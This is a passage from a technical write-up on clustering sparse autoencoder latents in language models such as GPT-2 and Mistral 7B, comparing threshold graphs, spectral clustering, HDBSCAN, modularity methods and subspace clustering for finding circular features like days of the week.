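| τ | Largest angle between neighbours | Flat circle | Half on a shared axis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 72.5° | 5 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 60.0° | 6 | 4 |
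| 0.6 | 53.1° | 7 | 5 |
| 0.7 | 45.6° | 8 | 6 |
| 0.8 | 36.9° | 10 | 7 |
| 0.9 | 25.8° | 14 | 10 |

If the latents for the four seasons are evenly spaced around a flat circle, adjacent latents have a cosine similarity of zero, so any positive threshold removes the edges between them and the circle can't be found. High thresholds favour concepts that the dictionary covers with many closely spaced latents, which Michaud and colleagues' measurements suggest are rare.

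Real latents are not evenly spaced. A ring can lose one link and remain connected as a chain, but losing a second splits it in two. Suppose the dictionary has no Thursday latent. At τ = 0.5, the other six days still form a chain from Friday round to Wednesday. If the Monday latent also lies 10 degrees closer to Sunday than even spacing would put it, its angle to Tuesday is 61 degrees and that link breaks too. The search then returns Tuesday and Wednesday as one candidate and Friday to Monday as another. Each covers less than half the circle, so someone looking at the plots could easily dismiss both.

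A threshold of τ = 0.5 is far stricter than necessary to exclude chance similarities in Mistral 7B. The cosine of two random directions in its 4,096 dimensions has a standard deviation of 1/√4096, or about 0.016, so 0.5 is 32 standard deviations from zero. Among 2.1 billion random pairs, the highest cosine would be about 0.10, so τ could drop to about that level before chance similarities created edges. For GPT-2, with 768 dimensions and roughly 25,000 latents, the highest chance value would be about 0.21, so the same τ is less strict there.

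Many edges with cosines between 0.1 and 0.5 probably reflect real structure, and some may belong to concepts with few latents. But lowering τ to include them could connect the whole dictionary, because real directions share so much structure. A neighbour limit without a threshold always keeps some edges, however weak they are. In a random dictionary of Mistral's size, a latent's nearest neighbour would have a cosine of only about 0.065, and the graph would still keep that edge.

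### How separate are the clusters' subspaces?

Engels and colleagues expect the clusters to span nearly perpendicular subspaces, with cosines between them no higher than about τ. This can fail, as in the earlier example of three directions in one plane. It can also fail when a latent outside a cluster is about as close to the cluster's members as they are to each other.

A threshold of 0.5 just joins two latents that are 60 degrees apart, because their cosine is 0.5. An outside latent whose cosine with each is just under 0.5 stays out, even though its cosine with the closest vector in their plane is √(2 × 0.25 / 1.5), or about 0.58. For m members that all have a cosine of 0.5 with one another and with the outside latent, its cosine with the closest vector in their span is √(m / (2(m + 1))), which is 0.66 for seven members and approaches 0.71 as the cluster grows.

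Very large clusters can't be nearly perpendicular to the rest of the dictionary. A cluster of 1,000 linearly independent latents spans about a quarter of Mistral's 4,096 dimensions, so even a random direction has a cosine of about √(1000/4096), or 0.49, with its subspace.

Engels and colleagues prove a related bound to estimate how many multidimensional features fit in an activation space. If every pair of vectors has an absolute cosine of at most δ, then groups of up to d vectors span subspaces with cosines of at most δd/(1 − δd) between them, provided that δd is below 1. With δ = 0.5, the bound gives no guarantee even for groups of two. Guaranteeing a cosine below 0.5 between groups of seven requires δ to be below about 0.048, which is lower than the highest cosine expected by chance in this dictionary. The proof also requires small cosines within each group, but clustering by similarity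 produces groups with large ones.

The neighbour limit weakens the claim further, because two latents with a cosine above τ can end up in different clusters if neither is among the other's kept neighbours. Two latents that point in exactly opposite directions can also be separated, because their cosine of −1 is below any threshold.

It's better to measure the separation between clusters than to assume it. For two clusters, a researcher can compute an orthonormal basis of each subspace and multiply one basis matrix by the transpose of the other. The largest singular value of the product is the cosine of the smallest angle between the subspaces. With 2,700 clusters, this means checking about 3.6 million pairs. If two small clusters score close to 1, their subspaces nearly share a direction, and it makes sense to run the later tests on their union as well.

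### Chains

Connected components put no limit on how different two latents in a cluster can be. If each link has a cosine of 0.6 and turns in a new direction, latents four links apart have a cosine of 0.13, and latents six links apart have a cosine of 0.05. The ring of days depends on this effect, called chaining, but it also lets one ambiguous latent merge two unrelated groups. A "March" latent that fires on both the month and the protest could connect calendar latents to political ones.

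Stricter edge criteria don't necessarily prevent groups from merging. At its strictest setting, *Preliminary results on building graphs from SAEs* kept only the 302 regression edges that appeared in every sample. These edges involve 227 latents, 98 of which still form a single component. The groups inside that component were less coherent than the small separate ones, and many had a member that didn't fit. More than 99.8% of the dictionary's 131,000 latents had no edges left.

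### Hubs

A hub is a latent that appears among the nearest neighbours of very many others. *Hubs in Space* (Radovanović, Nanopoulos and Ivanović, 2010) described such points as a general problem for high-dimensional data. Each latent has k nearest neighbours, so a latent appears in k neighbour lists on average, but the distribution can be very uneven. *GICDM* (2026) shows this for 20,000 points from a Gaussian distribution with k = 5. The distribution is much more skewed in 32 dimensions than in 4, with some points appearing in unusually many lists and others in none. The hubs are the points near the centre of the cloud, and high dimension alone does not create them.

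Decoder directions have an advantage here because they all have length 1. In a test with Gaussian data and ten neighbours, *Hubness Reduction Improves Sentence-BERT Semantic Spaces* (2023) found that scaling the points to unit length reduced the skewness of these counts from 11.62 to 0.37 at the highest dimension tried. But those scaled points were spread evenly over a sphere, and the directions in a trained dictionary may not be. If the decoder directions share a common component, the latents closest to their average will have above-average cosines with the other latents and could become hubs. Counting how often each latent is chosen as a neighbour would show whether this happens, with almost no extra work.

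In the either-way graph, k limits the length of each latent's neighbour list but not how many other lists the latent appears on. With k = 2, a hub that appears on 500 lists has at least 500 edges, and only τ can remove them. In the mutual graph, no latent has more than k edges, so with k = 2 every component is a chain or a closed ring.

The next table applies the three kinds of graph to small invented examples, all with cosine affinity and τ = 0.5:

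| Latents | Threshold only | Either-way, k = 2 | Mutual, k = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat circle of seven days | One cluster | One cluster | One cluster |
| Same circle, with three near-duplicates per day | One cluster of 21 | Seven clusters of 3 | Seven clusters of 3 |
| Two circles of seven, plus a latent with a cosine of 0.55 to one member of each | One cluster of 15 | One cluster of 15 | Two circles, extra latent isolated |
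| Hub with a cosine of 0.6 to seven latents that have cosines of 0.36 with each other | One cluster of 8 | One cluster of 8 | Hub with two others, five isolated |

In the second row, each latent's two nearest neighbours are the other two latents for its own day, so the links between days are dropped even though they would pass the threshold. Raising k to 3 would usually reconnect the week. The choice of k can therefore matter, although it hardly did for Mistral's days, and this is most likely in dictionaries with many duplicated latents. In the third row, the members of each circle have stronger links to their own neighbours (0.62) than to the extra latent (0.55), so the mutual rule removes the bridge. The same rule destroys the cluster in the last row, where the other seven latents are linked only through the hub.

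### What theory says about k

von Luxburg (2007), in *A Tutorial on Spectral Clustering*, recommends the either-way graph as a first choice, on the grounds that it tolerates badly chosen parameters better than the alternatives. A single threshold has trouble when some groups are tight and others loose, because a value that suits one will over-connect or break up the other. A neighbour limit adapts to both. For very large graphs the tutorial suggests a k of around log n, which is 11 for 65,536 latents. It suggests a considerably larger k for the mutual graph but offers no rule for choosing it, and it warns that none of this advice has a firm theoretical basis.

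The tutorial recommends a graph that is connected, or at least has far fewer components than the desired number of clusters, because spectral clustering will make the remaining cuts. This advice doesn't apply to the Mistral recipe, which uses the components themselves as the clusters, so a connected graph means that the search has failed.

Maier and colleagues treat the data as n random samples from a distribution whose clusters are dense regions, and ask when the points from each region will form exactly one connected component. For large n, this happens with high probability for any k between one constant times log n and another constant times n. The k that makes it most likely grows in proportion to n. A large k makes it very likely that the points within a region are all connected, and it does no harm until edges start to reach the next region.

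The latents for a concept don't fit this model well. In the model, a cluster's share of the points stays the same as n grows, so a cluster in a large sample has many members. The days of the week may have only seven latents among 65,536. Each of those seven then has at least one outsider among its nearest neighbours at k = 7, and at least five at k = 11, so the result depends on τ to remove those edges. When the data are noisy, Maier and colleagues also discard components smaller than a fixed fraction of n. Even a cutoff of 0.1% would delete every Mistral cluster with fewer than 66 latents, including a cluster of the seven day latents.

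Their comparison of the two rules may be more useful. Their bound on the chance of recovering a particular cluster depends only on that cluster in the mutual graph, but on the least distinct cluster in the data in the either-way graph. A dictionary probably contains many indistinct groups, so this favours the mutual rule for someone who wants a few clear features. The bounds show no substantial difference between the rules for recovering every cluster at once.

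### Letting the largest component set the threshold

Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom avoid choosing τ by hand. They build a co-activation graph with no neighbour limit and let the size of its largest component decide. For GPT-2 the procedure is:

1. Record which latents have an activation above 1.5 on each token.
2. Count how often each pair is active on the same token, and convert the counts to Jaccard similarities.
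3. Use a binary search to find a threshold at which the largest connected component has 200 latents or fewer.
4. Remove the edges below that threshold. Components with more than one latent are the clusters, and the remaining latents count as isolated.

Binary search works because the largest component never grows as τ rises. If the component is too large at τ = 0.5, the search tries 0.75, and otherwise it tries 0.25. Ten steps locate the threshold to within 0.001.

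This rule adapts to each dictionary, which is useful because typical Jaccard values vary with how often latents fire. But the most densely connected part of the graph then sets the threshold for every concept. In Gemma 2 2B, activations on the marker at the start of each text created so many strong edges that the search produced a very high threshold, and Clarke and colleagues had to exclude special tokens. They also found that the latents with the most edges had decoder directions similar to the vectors that encode a token's position. Latents that track position would fire alongside latents for any subject, so they would have many edges.

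The limit of 200 is arbitrary and can exclude concepts that a looser limit would keep. Mistral's largest cluster had about 1,000 latents at τ = 0.5, so applying the same limit to that graph would require a higher τ. If τ had to go above 0.62, a flat circle of seven days would be lost.

Clarke and colleagues' method found the days of the week in layer 0 of GPT-2 as a cluster of eight latents. Seven each fire on one day, and the eighth is a hub that fires along with the others when the token has no space in front of it. The seven single-day latents fire on different tokens, so the hub connects them. PCA on the latents' activations showed the days in order around a ring in the second and third components. Deleting high-degree latents to prevent chaining would have split this cluster into seven isolated latents. *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) describes the same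 structure in its own co-occurrence graphs, where specific latents fire with a general parent but rarely with each other.

Raising the threshold breaks up large hub-and-spoke clusters before small ones, the opposite of what happens with circles of decoder directions. Suppose a parent latent fires on every day of the week and seven equally common latents each fire on one day. The parent's Jaccard similarity with each of them is 1/7, or 0.14. In the same setup with twelve months, it is 1/12, or 0.08. A Jaccard threshold of 0.1 would therefore keep the days cluster and dissolve the months cluster, whereas a cosine threshold of 0.7 on flat circles keeps the months and dissolves the days.

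The method also found a months cluster in the same layer, but without May, whose latent was isolated. Clarke and colleagues don't explain why, but one possibility is that the latent also fires on the verb "may", which would lower its Jaccard similarity with the hub. In the example with a parent for all twelve months, a May latent that fires three times as often as the others has a similarity of 0.071 instead of 0.083, so a threshold between those values removes May alone.

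A lower threshold might recover May, but it is less likely to fix a gap in Gemma 2 2B, where one cluster covers the number words "two" to "ten" but leaves out "one". Clarke and colleagues trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that finds a direction in the model's activations, to detect the words "one" to "ten". The latent for "one" was closer to the probe's direction than any other latent, but it rarely fired with the other number latents. A co-activation threshold low enough to include it would probably also merge many unrelated groups, while an affinity based on decoder directions might connect it directly to the other number latents.

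## How does spectral clustering divide the graph?

Spectral clustering compares the total weight of the edges between groups with the total weight inside them, so it can separate two well-connected groups even when a few edges link them. Splitting the graph into connected components would merge those groups, because a single edge is enough to connect them. However, spectral clustering requires the researcher to choose the number of clusters K in advance, and it assigns every latent to one of them.

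### The normalised cut

Let the edge weight wᵢⱼ ≥ 0 be the affinity between latents i and j, with wᵢⱼ = 0 if no edge joins them. The degree gᵢ of latent i is the sum of its edge weights, and the volume vol(A) of a group A is the sum of its members' degrees. The cut between groups A and B is the total weight of the edges that join them.

Minimising the cut alone tends to slice off single, weakly attached nodes. Shi and Malik (2000), in *Normalized Cuts and Image Segmentation*, proposed dividing the cut by the volume on each side:

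Ncut(A, B) = cut(A, B)/vol(A) + cut(A, B)/vol(B)

All the edges of a lone latent cross the cut, so its term is 1, the highest possible value. With K groups, Ncut is the sum of K such terms, each comparing a group with everything outside it. Von Luxburg also explains Ncut using a random walk, in which a walker moves from latent to latent and picks each edge with a probability proportional to its weight. In the long run, cut(A, B)/vol(A) is the chance that a walker in A leaves A at the next step, so a low Ncut means that walkers rarely change groups.

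For example, take three latents for January, February and March, and three for protests, rallies and strikes. Every pair within a group has an affinity of 0.6. The March latent also has an affinity of 0.6 with the protest latent, because it fires on both senses of "march". All seven edges have the same weight, so no threshold can separate the two groups. The normalised cut can:

| Division | Weight cut | Ncut |
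|---|---|---|
| January against the other five | 1.2 | 1.2/1.2 + 1.2/7.2 = 1.17 |
| January and February against the other four | 1.2 | 1.2/2.4 + 1.2/6.0 = 0.70 |
| Months against politics | 0.6 | 0.6/4.2 + 0.6/4.2 = 0.29 |

Minimizing the plain cut would also give the last division here. But if we added a "fiscal year" latent whose only edge connected it to January with weight 0.5, minimizing the plain cut would isolate the new latent, because that cuts a total edge weight of only 0.5. The Ncut of that division would be 1.06, compared with 0.26 for separating the months from politics.

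Six latents can be divided into two groups in only 31 ways, so we could check them all. A whole dictionary has far too many possible divisions to check, and Shi and Malik include a proof that finding the lowest Ncut is NP-complete, which means that nobody knows an efficient exact method.

### From cuts to eigenvectors

Spectral clustering solves an easier problem. It gives each latent a number yᵢ and looks for the numbers that minimise

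Σ wᵢⱼ(yᵢ − yⱼ)² / Σ gᵢyᵢ²

where the upper sum runs over pairs of latents. Strongly connected latents should therefore get similar numbers. A further condition, Σ gᵢyᵢ = 0, rules out giving every latent the same number. If y could take only two values, one for each group, this would be exactly the Ncut problem. Allowing any values turns it into an eigenvector problem, which standard software can solve.

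The solution satisfies a simple equation at every latent: its number minus the weighted average of its neighbours' numbers equals λ times its number. Here λ is the eigenvalue, and we want the smallest one above zero. In the example, symmetry lets us set January and February to 1, March to b, protests to −b, and rallies and strikes to −1. The equations for January and March are then

1 − (1 + b)/2 = λ and b − (1 + 1 − b)/3 = λb

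and the solution with the smallest λ is λ = 0.20 and b = 0.59. The signs recover the two groups. March is closer to zero than January because one of its three edges leads to the other group. The eigenvalue is lower than the best Ncut of 0.29, as it has to be, because the easier problem allows more solutions.

For K clusters, the full algorithm is:

1. Build the weight matrix W, which must be symmetric and non-negative, and set its diagonal to zero.
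2. Compute the degrees and put them on the diagonal of a matrix D.
3. Form a normalised Laplacian matrix, either L_rw = I − D⁻¹W or L_sym = I − D^(−1/2)WD^(−1/2). The two have the same eigenvalues.
4. Find the eigenvectors for the K smallest eigenvalues and place them side by side as columns. Row i now gives K coordinates for latent i.
5. If using L_sym, divide each row by its length.
6. Group the rows with k-means, which alternates between assigning each row to the nearest of K centres and moving each centre to the average of its rows.

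*On Spectral Clustering*, by Ng, Jordan and Weiss, uses L_sym and includes step 5. In the example, this version places January and February at 50 degrees, March at 35, and the political latents at the matching negative angles, so k-means can easily separate the two groups. The row division corrects for an extra factor of √gᵢ in the eigenvectors of L_sym, a factor that pulls weakly connected latents towards the origin.

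von Luxburg recommends L_rw, which doesn't have that factor. The concern is that step 5 also magnifies noise. A latent with coordinates of 0.001 and 0.002 becomes one with 0.45 and 0.89, and then looks like a firm member of some cluster. Ng and colleagues have the opposite worry, that a related method without the row division may do badly when some clusters are much more strongly connected than others. Latents vary widely in degree, so both concerns apply, and it's sensible to check where the low-degree latents end up. von Luxburg advises against the unnormalised matrix D − W, which can split off single points when its eigenvalues are not well below the smallest degree. In a sparse graph of latents, the smallest degree may be close to zero.

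For step 6, scikit-learn's *SpectralClustering*, a widely used Python implementation, offers two alternatives to k-means, whose results can depend on its random starting centres. One repeatedly rotates the coordinates to bring them closer to a strict division into clusters. The other gets the clusters from a matrix factorisation, without iterations or a random start. Shi and Malik avoid step 6 by splitting the graph in two at the best point along one eigenvector, then repeating the procedure on each part. They argue that errors accumulate in the higher eigenvectors, while Ng and colleagues cite experiments in which using K eigenvectors at once worked better.

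von Luxburg says that spectral clustering isn't guaranteed to come close to the lowest possible cut, and gives the example of a ladder-shaped graph with some rungs missing. The best division cuts the two rails, but unnormalised spectral clustering cuts all the remaining rungs, however long the ladder is. *Lecture Notes on Spectral Graph Methods* (2016) warns that some of von Luxburg's claims about such guarantees in the tutorial are wrong. For a division in two there is a standard bound: the best split along the second eigenvector of L_rw cuts at most √(2λ) times the volume of the smaller side. The bound is loose, though, and is little help for a division into 1,000 clusters.

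### The search in GPT-2

Engels and colleagues used spectral clustering to divide the roughly 25,000 latents of a layer 7 dictionary for GPT-2 into 1,000 clusters, with angular similarity as the affinity. They plotted the reconstructed points of about 500 clusters along the first four principal components and inspected the plots by eye. Each cluster took up to ten minutes to process. In the three most interesting clusters, the points formed circles for the days of the week, the months of the year and the years of the twentieth century.

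So the method can find multidimensional features in a real dictionary, but it's harder to say which settings made that possible. Engels and colleagues mention no threshold or neighbour limit, so the graph was probably complete, with an edge between every pair of latents. They call the number of clusters "n_clusters", the name of scikit-learn's parameter, which suggests that they used that library. They don't say which method they used for the assignment step.

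### Latents that belong to no group

Step 6 assigns every latent to its nearest centre, however far away, so unrelated latents that a threshold graph would leave isolated still join a cluster. With 25,000 latents and 1,000 clusters, the average cluster has 25 members. If the seven day latents land in a cluster of average size, they share it with 18 others.

The extra latents can hide the circle if they fire often enough. Suppose all the latents in the cluster fire one at a time and at the same strength, and the extra ones are perpendicular to a flat circle of days. The variance of the seven day latents is spread over two dimensions, so each dimension has as much variance as 3.5 day latents. An unrelated latent that fires more than 3.5 times as often as a day latent therefore adds more variance than either dimension of the circle. Five such latents would push the circle out of the first four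 components.

One remedy is to prune the clusters before reconstructing, by dropping the latents with the smallest share of their edge weight inside their own cluster. This only works if the graph is sparse, because in a complete graph the share is tiny for every latent.

### Background edges in a complete graph

The table breaks down the edge weight of one day latent in a dictionary the size of GPT-2's. It assumes that a shared "intensity" axis accounts for half of each day direction's squared length, and that the other 24,993 latents point in random directions in 768 dimensions.

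| Graph | Weight to the six other days | Weight to all other latents | Days' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete, affinity 1 − θ/π | 3.9 | 12,497 | 0.03% |
| Complete, cosine with negatives set to 0 | 2.5 | 360 | 0.7% |
| The latent's ten nearest neighbours, cosine | 2.4 | 0.8 | 75% |
| Cosine of at least 0.5 | 1.6 | 0 | 100% |

In the complete angular graph, a random walk that starts at the Monday latent almost always leaves the group of seven day-of-the-week latents at the next step. Each day latent's edges to the other six have a total weight of 3.9, only slightly more than the roughly 3.0 expected in a group of seven random latents. If the day latents lay on a flat circle, their total would be lower than the random group's.

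These totals overstate the problem in one respect, because a background that was exactly the same for every pair would affect only the first eigenvector, and the later ones would still follow the stronger edges. For small cosines, 1 − θ/π is close to 0.5 plus the cosine divided by π. Apart from the constant, the complete angular graph is therefore nearly a scaled cosine matrix, which has at most 768 non-zero eigenvalues in GPT-2. Its eigenvectors give the latents' coordinates along the principal components of the whole dictionary.

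If Engels and colleagues used this formula, most of their 1,000 eigenvectors described those components. Their last step would then have been close to running k-means on the decoder directions, rescaled so that each component counts equally. That could find the days, provided the shared axis keeps all seven on the same side of the origin. It would be unlikely to find a flat circle, because the circle's directions average to zero and none of them are near that centre.

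Removing weak edges is the simplest remedy. Von Luxburg notes that a complete graph is useful only if the similarity function falls quickly with distance, and the usual choice is the Gaussian exp(−‖dᵢ − dⱼ‖²/(2σ²)). The width σ then replaces the threshold, and the result can be very sensitive to it. In the setting of the table, the days' share is 0.25% at σ = 0.5 and 97% at σ = 0.25. Ng and colleagues try many values of σ and keep the one that gives the tightest clusters of rows in step 6.

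### Long rings are cheap to cut

Once the graph is sparse, the shape of a group matters. Suppose m latents form a ring, each joined to its two neighbours by edges of weight w. Every latent has degree 2w, so half the ring has volume mw. Cutting the ring in half removes two edges of total weight 2w, so the Ncut is 2/m + 2/m = 4/m. The second eigenvalue of the ring is 1 − cos(2π/m).

| Latents in the ring | Second eigenvalue | Ncut for halving it |
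|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.38 | 0.58 (three against four) |
| 12 | 0.13 | 0.33 |
| 30 | 0.02 | 0.13 |
| 100 | 0.002 | 0.04 |

Halving a group of 100 latents in which every pair is joined by an edge of equal weight would give a normalized cut of 1.01, about 25 times the value for the ring.

Because K is fixed, the algorithm cuts the graph where doing so removes the smallest share of the clusters' edge weight. Separating a compact group with 10% of its edge weight outside it needs an eigenvector with an eigenvalue of about 0.1. A ring of 100 latents has 15 eigenvalues below 0.1, so it can take up 15 of the K eigenvectors before that group is separated. The ring would then probably be split into several arcs, each a candidate cluster that looks like a short curve. The days of the week are much less likely to be split this way, because a ring of seven has only one eigenvalue below about 0.38.

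The theory has the same weakness. Ng and colleagues prove that their algorithm recovers the true clusters if the links between clusters are weak and each cluster is hard to split. The maximum linkage under which the proof holds is proportional to the second-smallest eigenvalue of the most easily split cluster. That eigenvalue is about 190 times smaller for a ring of 100 than for a ring of seven, so a single long ring among the clusters practically removes the guarantee for all of them.

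The place where a ring gets cut is also arbitrary. An even ring of 100 points can be halved in 50 equally good ways, and small numerical differences decide between them. Shi and Malik had this problem with images. Some eigenvectors changed smoothly across a region instead of jumping at a boundary, so many splitting points gave nearly the same Ncut. Shi and Malik ignored these eigenvectors. Their test sorts an eigenvector's values into bins and divides the smallest count by the largest. If the ratio is above 0.06, they don't use the eigenvector for a split. On a long ring the eigenvector is a cosine wave, which has a ratio of about 0.3 with ten bins, so this rule would not split the ring. Most implementations with a fixed K don't have such a test.

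Linking each latent to more neighbours also helps keep a circle in one cluster. If each latent in a ring of m latents has equal edges to r latents on either side, cutting the ring in half gives a normalized cut of 2(r + 1)/m. For 100 latents, going from one neighbour on each side to five raises this value from 0.04 to 0.12. If spectral clustering still splits a circle into arcs, running the later tests on unions of strongly linked clusters can reunite them.

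Spectral clustering kept GPT-2's circle of years in one cluster, even though a century could easily form a long ring. Engels and colleagues don't say how many latents that cluster contains. It may have only a few, or the complete graph may have kept the ring whole, because it connects each latent to all the others and not just to its neighbours on the ring.

### Negative affinities

scikit-learn requires non-negative affinities but doesn't check them, so a user can pass in a raw cosine matrix without being told that anything is wrong.

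In the flat circle of days, Monday's cosines with the other six days add up to exactly −1, so Monday has a negative degree if the graph contains only the seven days. The square root in L_sym is then undefined, and some of the walker's probabilities would be negative. In a full dictionary, each degree also includes cosines with the other latents. For 25,000 random directions in 768 dimensions, the sum of these cosines has a standard deviation of about 5.7 around zero, so nearly half of the degrees would be negative.

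Setting negative cosines to zero or taking their absolute values fixes the arithmetic. The signed Laplacian instead uses absolute values for the degrees but keeps the signs in W, so that negative edges push latents towards opposite values of y. It suits social networks, where a negative edge means hostility, but it's wrong for finding subspaces because it would tend to put Monday and Thursday in different clusters.

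### Disconnected graphs and isolated latents

Removing edges to suppress the background can disconnect the graph. The Laplacian has one zero eigenvalue for every connected component, and the matching eigenvectors only record which component each latent belongs to. If there are exactly K components, the algorithm returns them unchanged. If there are more, the solver must pick K from a larger set of equally good eigenvectors, and the resulting clusters can combine components that have no edge between them. Varoquaux, Cheung and colleagues note in *Algorithms for spectral clustering*, the source code of scikit-learn's version, that results for a disconnected graph "make little sense". The Mistral 7B graph would have this problem at K = 1,000, because it had about 2,700 components with at least two latents.

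The usual remedy is to treat each component separately. Small components can go straight to the later tests as candidate clusters. Only the large ones need spectral clustering, each with its own number of clusters.

Isolated latents should be removed first and listed as unclustered. Each has degree zero, so step 3 would divide by zero. Each is also its own connected component and adds a zero eigenvalue, so a few thousand of them could take up all K eigenvectors.

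Lowering τ until the graph is connected is a poor alternative, because the threshold for the whole dictionary then depends on the most isolated latent. An either-way neighbour graph without a threshold usually has far fewer components, but it keeps weak edges for unrelated latents, and those edges determine which cluster each of these latents joins.

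## What changes if another algorithm replaces spectral clustering?

Some alternatives to spectral clustering don't need K in advance, and some can leave some latents unassigned. All of them define a cluster differently, so they can return different candidates from the same dictionary.

| Algorithm | What counts as a cluster | What the researcher sets | Can it leave latents out? |
|---|---|---|---|
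| Spectral clustering | A group with little of its edge weight leading outside | K | No |
| HDBSCAN | A dense region surrounded by a sparser one | Smallest cluster size, number of neighbours | Yes |
| Louvain and Leiden | A group with more internal edge weight than its members' degrees predict | Optionally, a resolution | Only latents without edges |
| k-subspace clustering | Directions close to one low-dimensional subspace | K and the subspaces' dimension | No |

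### HDBSCAN and the latents it rejects

HDBSCAN builds a single-linkage tree of nested clusters and cuts each branch at its own level. The distance between two latents is usually 1 minus the cosine similarity of their decoder directions.

1. For each latent, find the distance to its nth nearest neighbour, called its core distance. A large value means that the latent is in a sparse region.
2. Replace the distance between two latents with the largest of three numbers: the distance itself and their two core distances.
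3. Build the single-linkage tree from the new distances.
4. Follow the tree down from the top. Where a branch splits, accept the split only if both sides reach the smallest cluster size. Otherwise, treat the smaller side as latents that have dropped out.
5. Keep the branches that hold the most latents over the widest range of distances, and label all other latents as noise.

A search with a single threshold of τ = 0.7 finds a flat circle of months but misses the circle of days. HDBSCAN can find both if each circle is denser than its surroundings.

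The neighbour count in step 1 can still prevent the algorithm from detecting a ring. If the days lie on a flat circle, each latent has only two close neighbours. The third nearest would be an unrelated latent, at a distance of about 0.85 in a dictionary like GPT-2's, so with a count of three the days would look no denser than random directions. If a shared "intensity" axis accounts for half of each direction's squared length, the third nearest is another day, at 0.61. Software packages differ on whether the count includes the latent itself, so a count of three can mean the second neighbour or the third.

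A group of researchers ran HDBSCAN on dictionaries for GPT-2 and Gemma 2 2B, which have about 25,000 and 16,000 latents per layer, respectively. In one set of runs, they set both the minimum cluster size and the neighbour count to 3, and prevented clusters from splitting at distances below 0.3. HDBSCAN labelled more than 90% of the latents as noise in every Gemma layer. In GPT-2, the highest share it clustered in any layer was about 35%, in layer 4.

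The replacement algorithm still found the days of the week in layer 5 of GPT-2. The cluster had eight latents, including one for the word "yesterday", and a PCA plot showed the same kind of curved arrangement that Engels and colleagues had found. The cluster had far fewer unrelated members to remove than a spectral cluster of average size would have. Other clusters were just as coherent but less promising as multidimensional features, such as one in layer 5 with five latents for different uses of the word "side".

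Labelling many latents as noise may be correct, because most may belong to no multidimensional feature. Close neighbours are also probably rarer in Gemma's dictionaries, which have seven latents per dimension of the activation space, than in GPT-2's, which have 32. The more serious problem is that HDBSCAN on cosine distance, like a cosine graph, will usually fail to group a concept's latents if they are perpendicular to one another.

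### Louvain, Leiden and modularity

Louvain and Leiden look for the division of a graph with the highest modularity. This is the share of edge weight inside clusters minus the share expected if the latents had the same degrees but random edges:

Q = Σ [ e(A)/M − (vol(A)/2M)² ]

The sum runs over the clusters. M is the total edge weight of the graph, e(A) is the edge weight inside cluster A, and vol(A) is the volume of A, as in the normalised cut. Putting every latent in one cluster gives a modularity of zero.

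In the earlier graph, where the edge between "March" and "protest" links three month latents to three political ones, M is 4.2. Each group has an internal weight of 1.8 and a volume of 4.2, so the correct division scores 2 × (1.8/4.2 − 0.25), or 0.36. No other division scores higher, and the researcher doesn't have to specify the number of clusters.

Louvain starts with every latent in its own cluster and moves latents one at a time to whichever neighbouring cluster raises modularity most. When no move raises modularity, it turns each cluster into a single node and repeats the procedure on the smaller graph. Traag, Waltman and van Eck (2018), in *From Louvain to Leiden*, showed that this can produce disconnected clusters, in which some members have no path between them inside the cluster. This can happen when a latent that links two halves of a cluster moves away and moving any one of the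 remaining latents would not raise modularity. In their experiments, up to 25% of Louvain's clusters were badly connected and up to 16% were disconnected. Leiden guarantees connected clusters and runs faster, so there is little reason to prefer Louvain.

Both algorithms share a weakness of modularity called the resolution limit. Merging clusters A and B raises modularity whenever the edge weight between them exceeds vol(A)vol(B)/2M, which shrinks as the rest of the graph grows. The months and the political latents stay separate only while M is below 14.7. Once the graph has about 25 edges of weight 0.6, merging the two groups gives higher modularity, even though the six latents haven't changed. In a full dictionary, one stray edge can therefore merge two small groups, as it does with connected components.

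Fortunato and Barthélemy, in *Resolution limit in community detection*, found that a cluster is most likely to hide smaller groups when it has around √(2L) internal links or fewer, where L is the number of links in the graph. For Mistral's either-way graph with k = 2, before the threshold removes any edges, √(2L) is between about 360 and 510, far more than the seven links in a ring of seven days.

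The limit matters for the search by Bhalla and colleagues, who used Louvain to group latents by their Ising couplings. Suppose every concept has ten latents, all linked to one another. The limit would be about 66 links, or 12 fully linked latents, in their artificial data with 48 shapes, and about 540 links, or 33 fully linked latents, in a dictionary of 32,768 latents. Louvain's success on the artificial data is therefore weak evidence that it can separate small groups in the full dictionary.

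Modularity's resolution limit does help with long rings, which spectral clustering tends to cut into arcs. In a graph with 100,000 equally weighted edges, the expected number of edges between the two halves of a 100-latent ring is 0.05 by chance. The actual number is two, so modularity keeps the ring whole.

Many implementations have a resolution parameter that multiplies the expected weight. Raising it enough to separate the months from the political latents would also split any ring of ten or more latents with the same edge weights, such as a circle of twelve months. *Community Detection via Maximization of Modularity and Its Variants* (2015) describes changing the edge weights instead as a way to get much finer resolution. For example, weighting each edge by the number of neighbours its two ends share would remove the link between "March" and "protest", which share none. It would also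 remove every link in the ring of days, because adjacent latents there share no neighbours either.

### Fitting subspaces directly

The methods so far describe each pair of latents with a single number. k-subspace clustering compares each latent with a whole subspace, which is closer to what the search is trying to find. The k in its name is the number of clusters, K. The procedure is k-means with a subspace in place of each centre:

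1. Start with K subspaces, each described by a matrix U whose q columns are perpendicular unit vectors.
2. Assign each latent to the subspace that contains the largest share of its decoder direction's squared length, ‖Uᵀd‖².
3. Refit each subspace to its new members, using the top q singular vectors of their directions.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no latent changes cluster.

Neither step can increase the total squared distance between the latents and their subspaces, so the procedure converges, but the result depends on the starting point.

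An algorithm that fits a subspace to each cluster can group perpendicular latents. For example, three latents might lie in one plane, at 0, 20 and 90 degrees. The third is perpendicular to the first and has a cosine of 0.34 with the second, so a cosine graph with τ = 0.5 doesn't connect it to either. But a two-dimensional subspace fitted to the first two is the whole plane, so it contains the third. An unrelated latent in the 3,584 dimensions of Gemma 2 9B would have only about 0.06% of its squared length in that plane.

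However, the method can't identify which latents belong together unless their directions lie along more axes than the subspace has dimensions. Any two latents fit a plane perfectly, even if they are unrelated. Suppose four latents for the seasons are at right angles in one plane, and four for the compass points are at right angles in another. Grouping them by concept leaves no error, but neither does grouping spring and autumn with north and south, because those four also span only two dimensions. The same ambiguity affects capture, where a concept has no more latents than dimensions, and the arrangement that Michaud and colleagues found when distance from the centre varied, with one latent for each end of each axis. In these cases, a researcher would need to look at firing patterns because the directions don't determine the grouping.

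The clustering also has to use decoder directions, not activations. Classical subspace clustering assigns each data point to one subspace, but Bhalla and colleagues point out that an activation is a sum of contributions from several subspaces.

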